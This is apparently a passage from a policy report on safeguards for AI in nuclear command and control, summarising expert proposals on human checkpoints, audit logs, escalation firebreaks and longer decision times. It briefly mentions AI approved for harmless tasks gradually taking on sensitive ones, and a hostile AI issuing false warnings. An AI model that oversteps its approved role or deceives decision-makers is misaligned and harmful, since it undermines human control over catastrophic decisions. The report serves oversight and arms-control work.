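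The Washington specialists suggested testing people and AI together, since a reliable model may still make its users careless. They also suggested a system for reporting incidents, and measures to stop AI approved for a harmless job such as maintenance from gradually taking on sensitive ones. Annett and Giordano would add compulsory human checkpoints and decision logs for auditors. Kimball proposes talks between nuclear states on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

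The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into safeguards like these. States would find it difficult to verify each other's safeguards, because no government will let a rival inspect its launch software. Even a state's review of its own systems could find many faults without proving that none were left, because, as Shanahan points out, no current simulation can capture all of NC3 in a real crisis.

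None of these checks would give a leader more time. One panellist at the Washington meeting said that slowness can help calm a nuclear crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy, and the specialists thought this conflicted with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates called for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The extra time would help leaders catch a false warning from any source, including a hostile AI. But a government will accept the delay only if it believes that enough of its forces would survive an attack while it waited.
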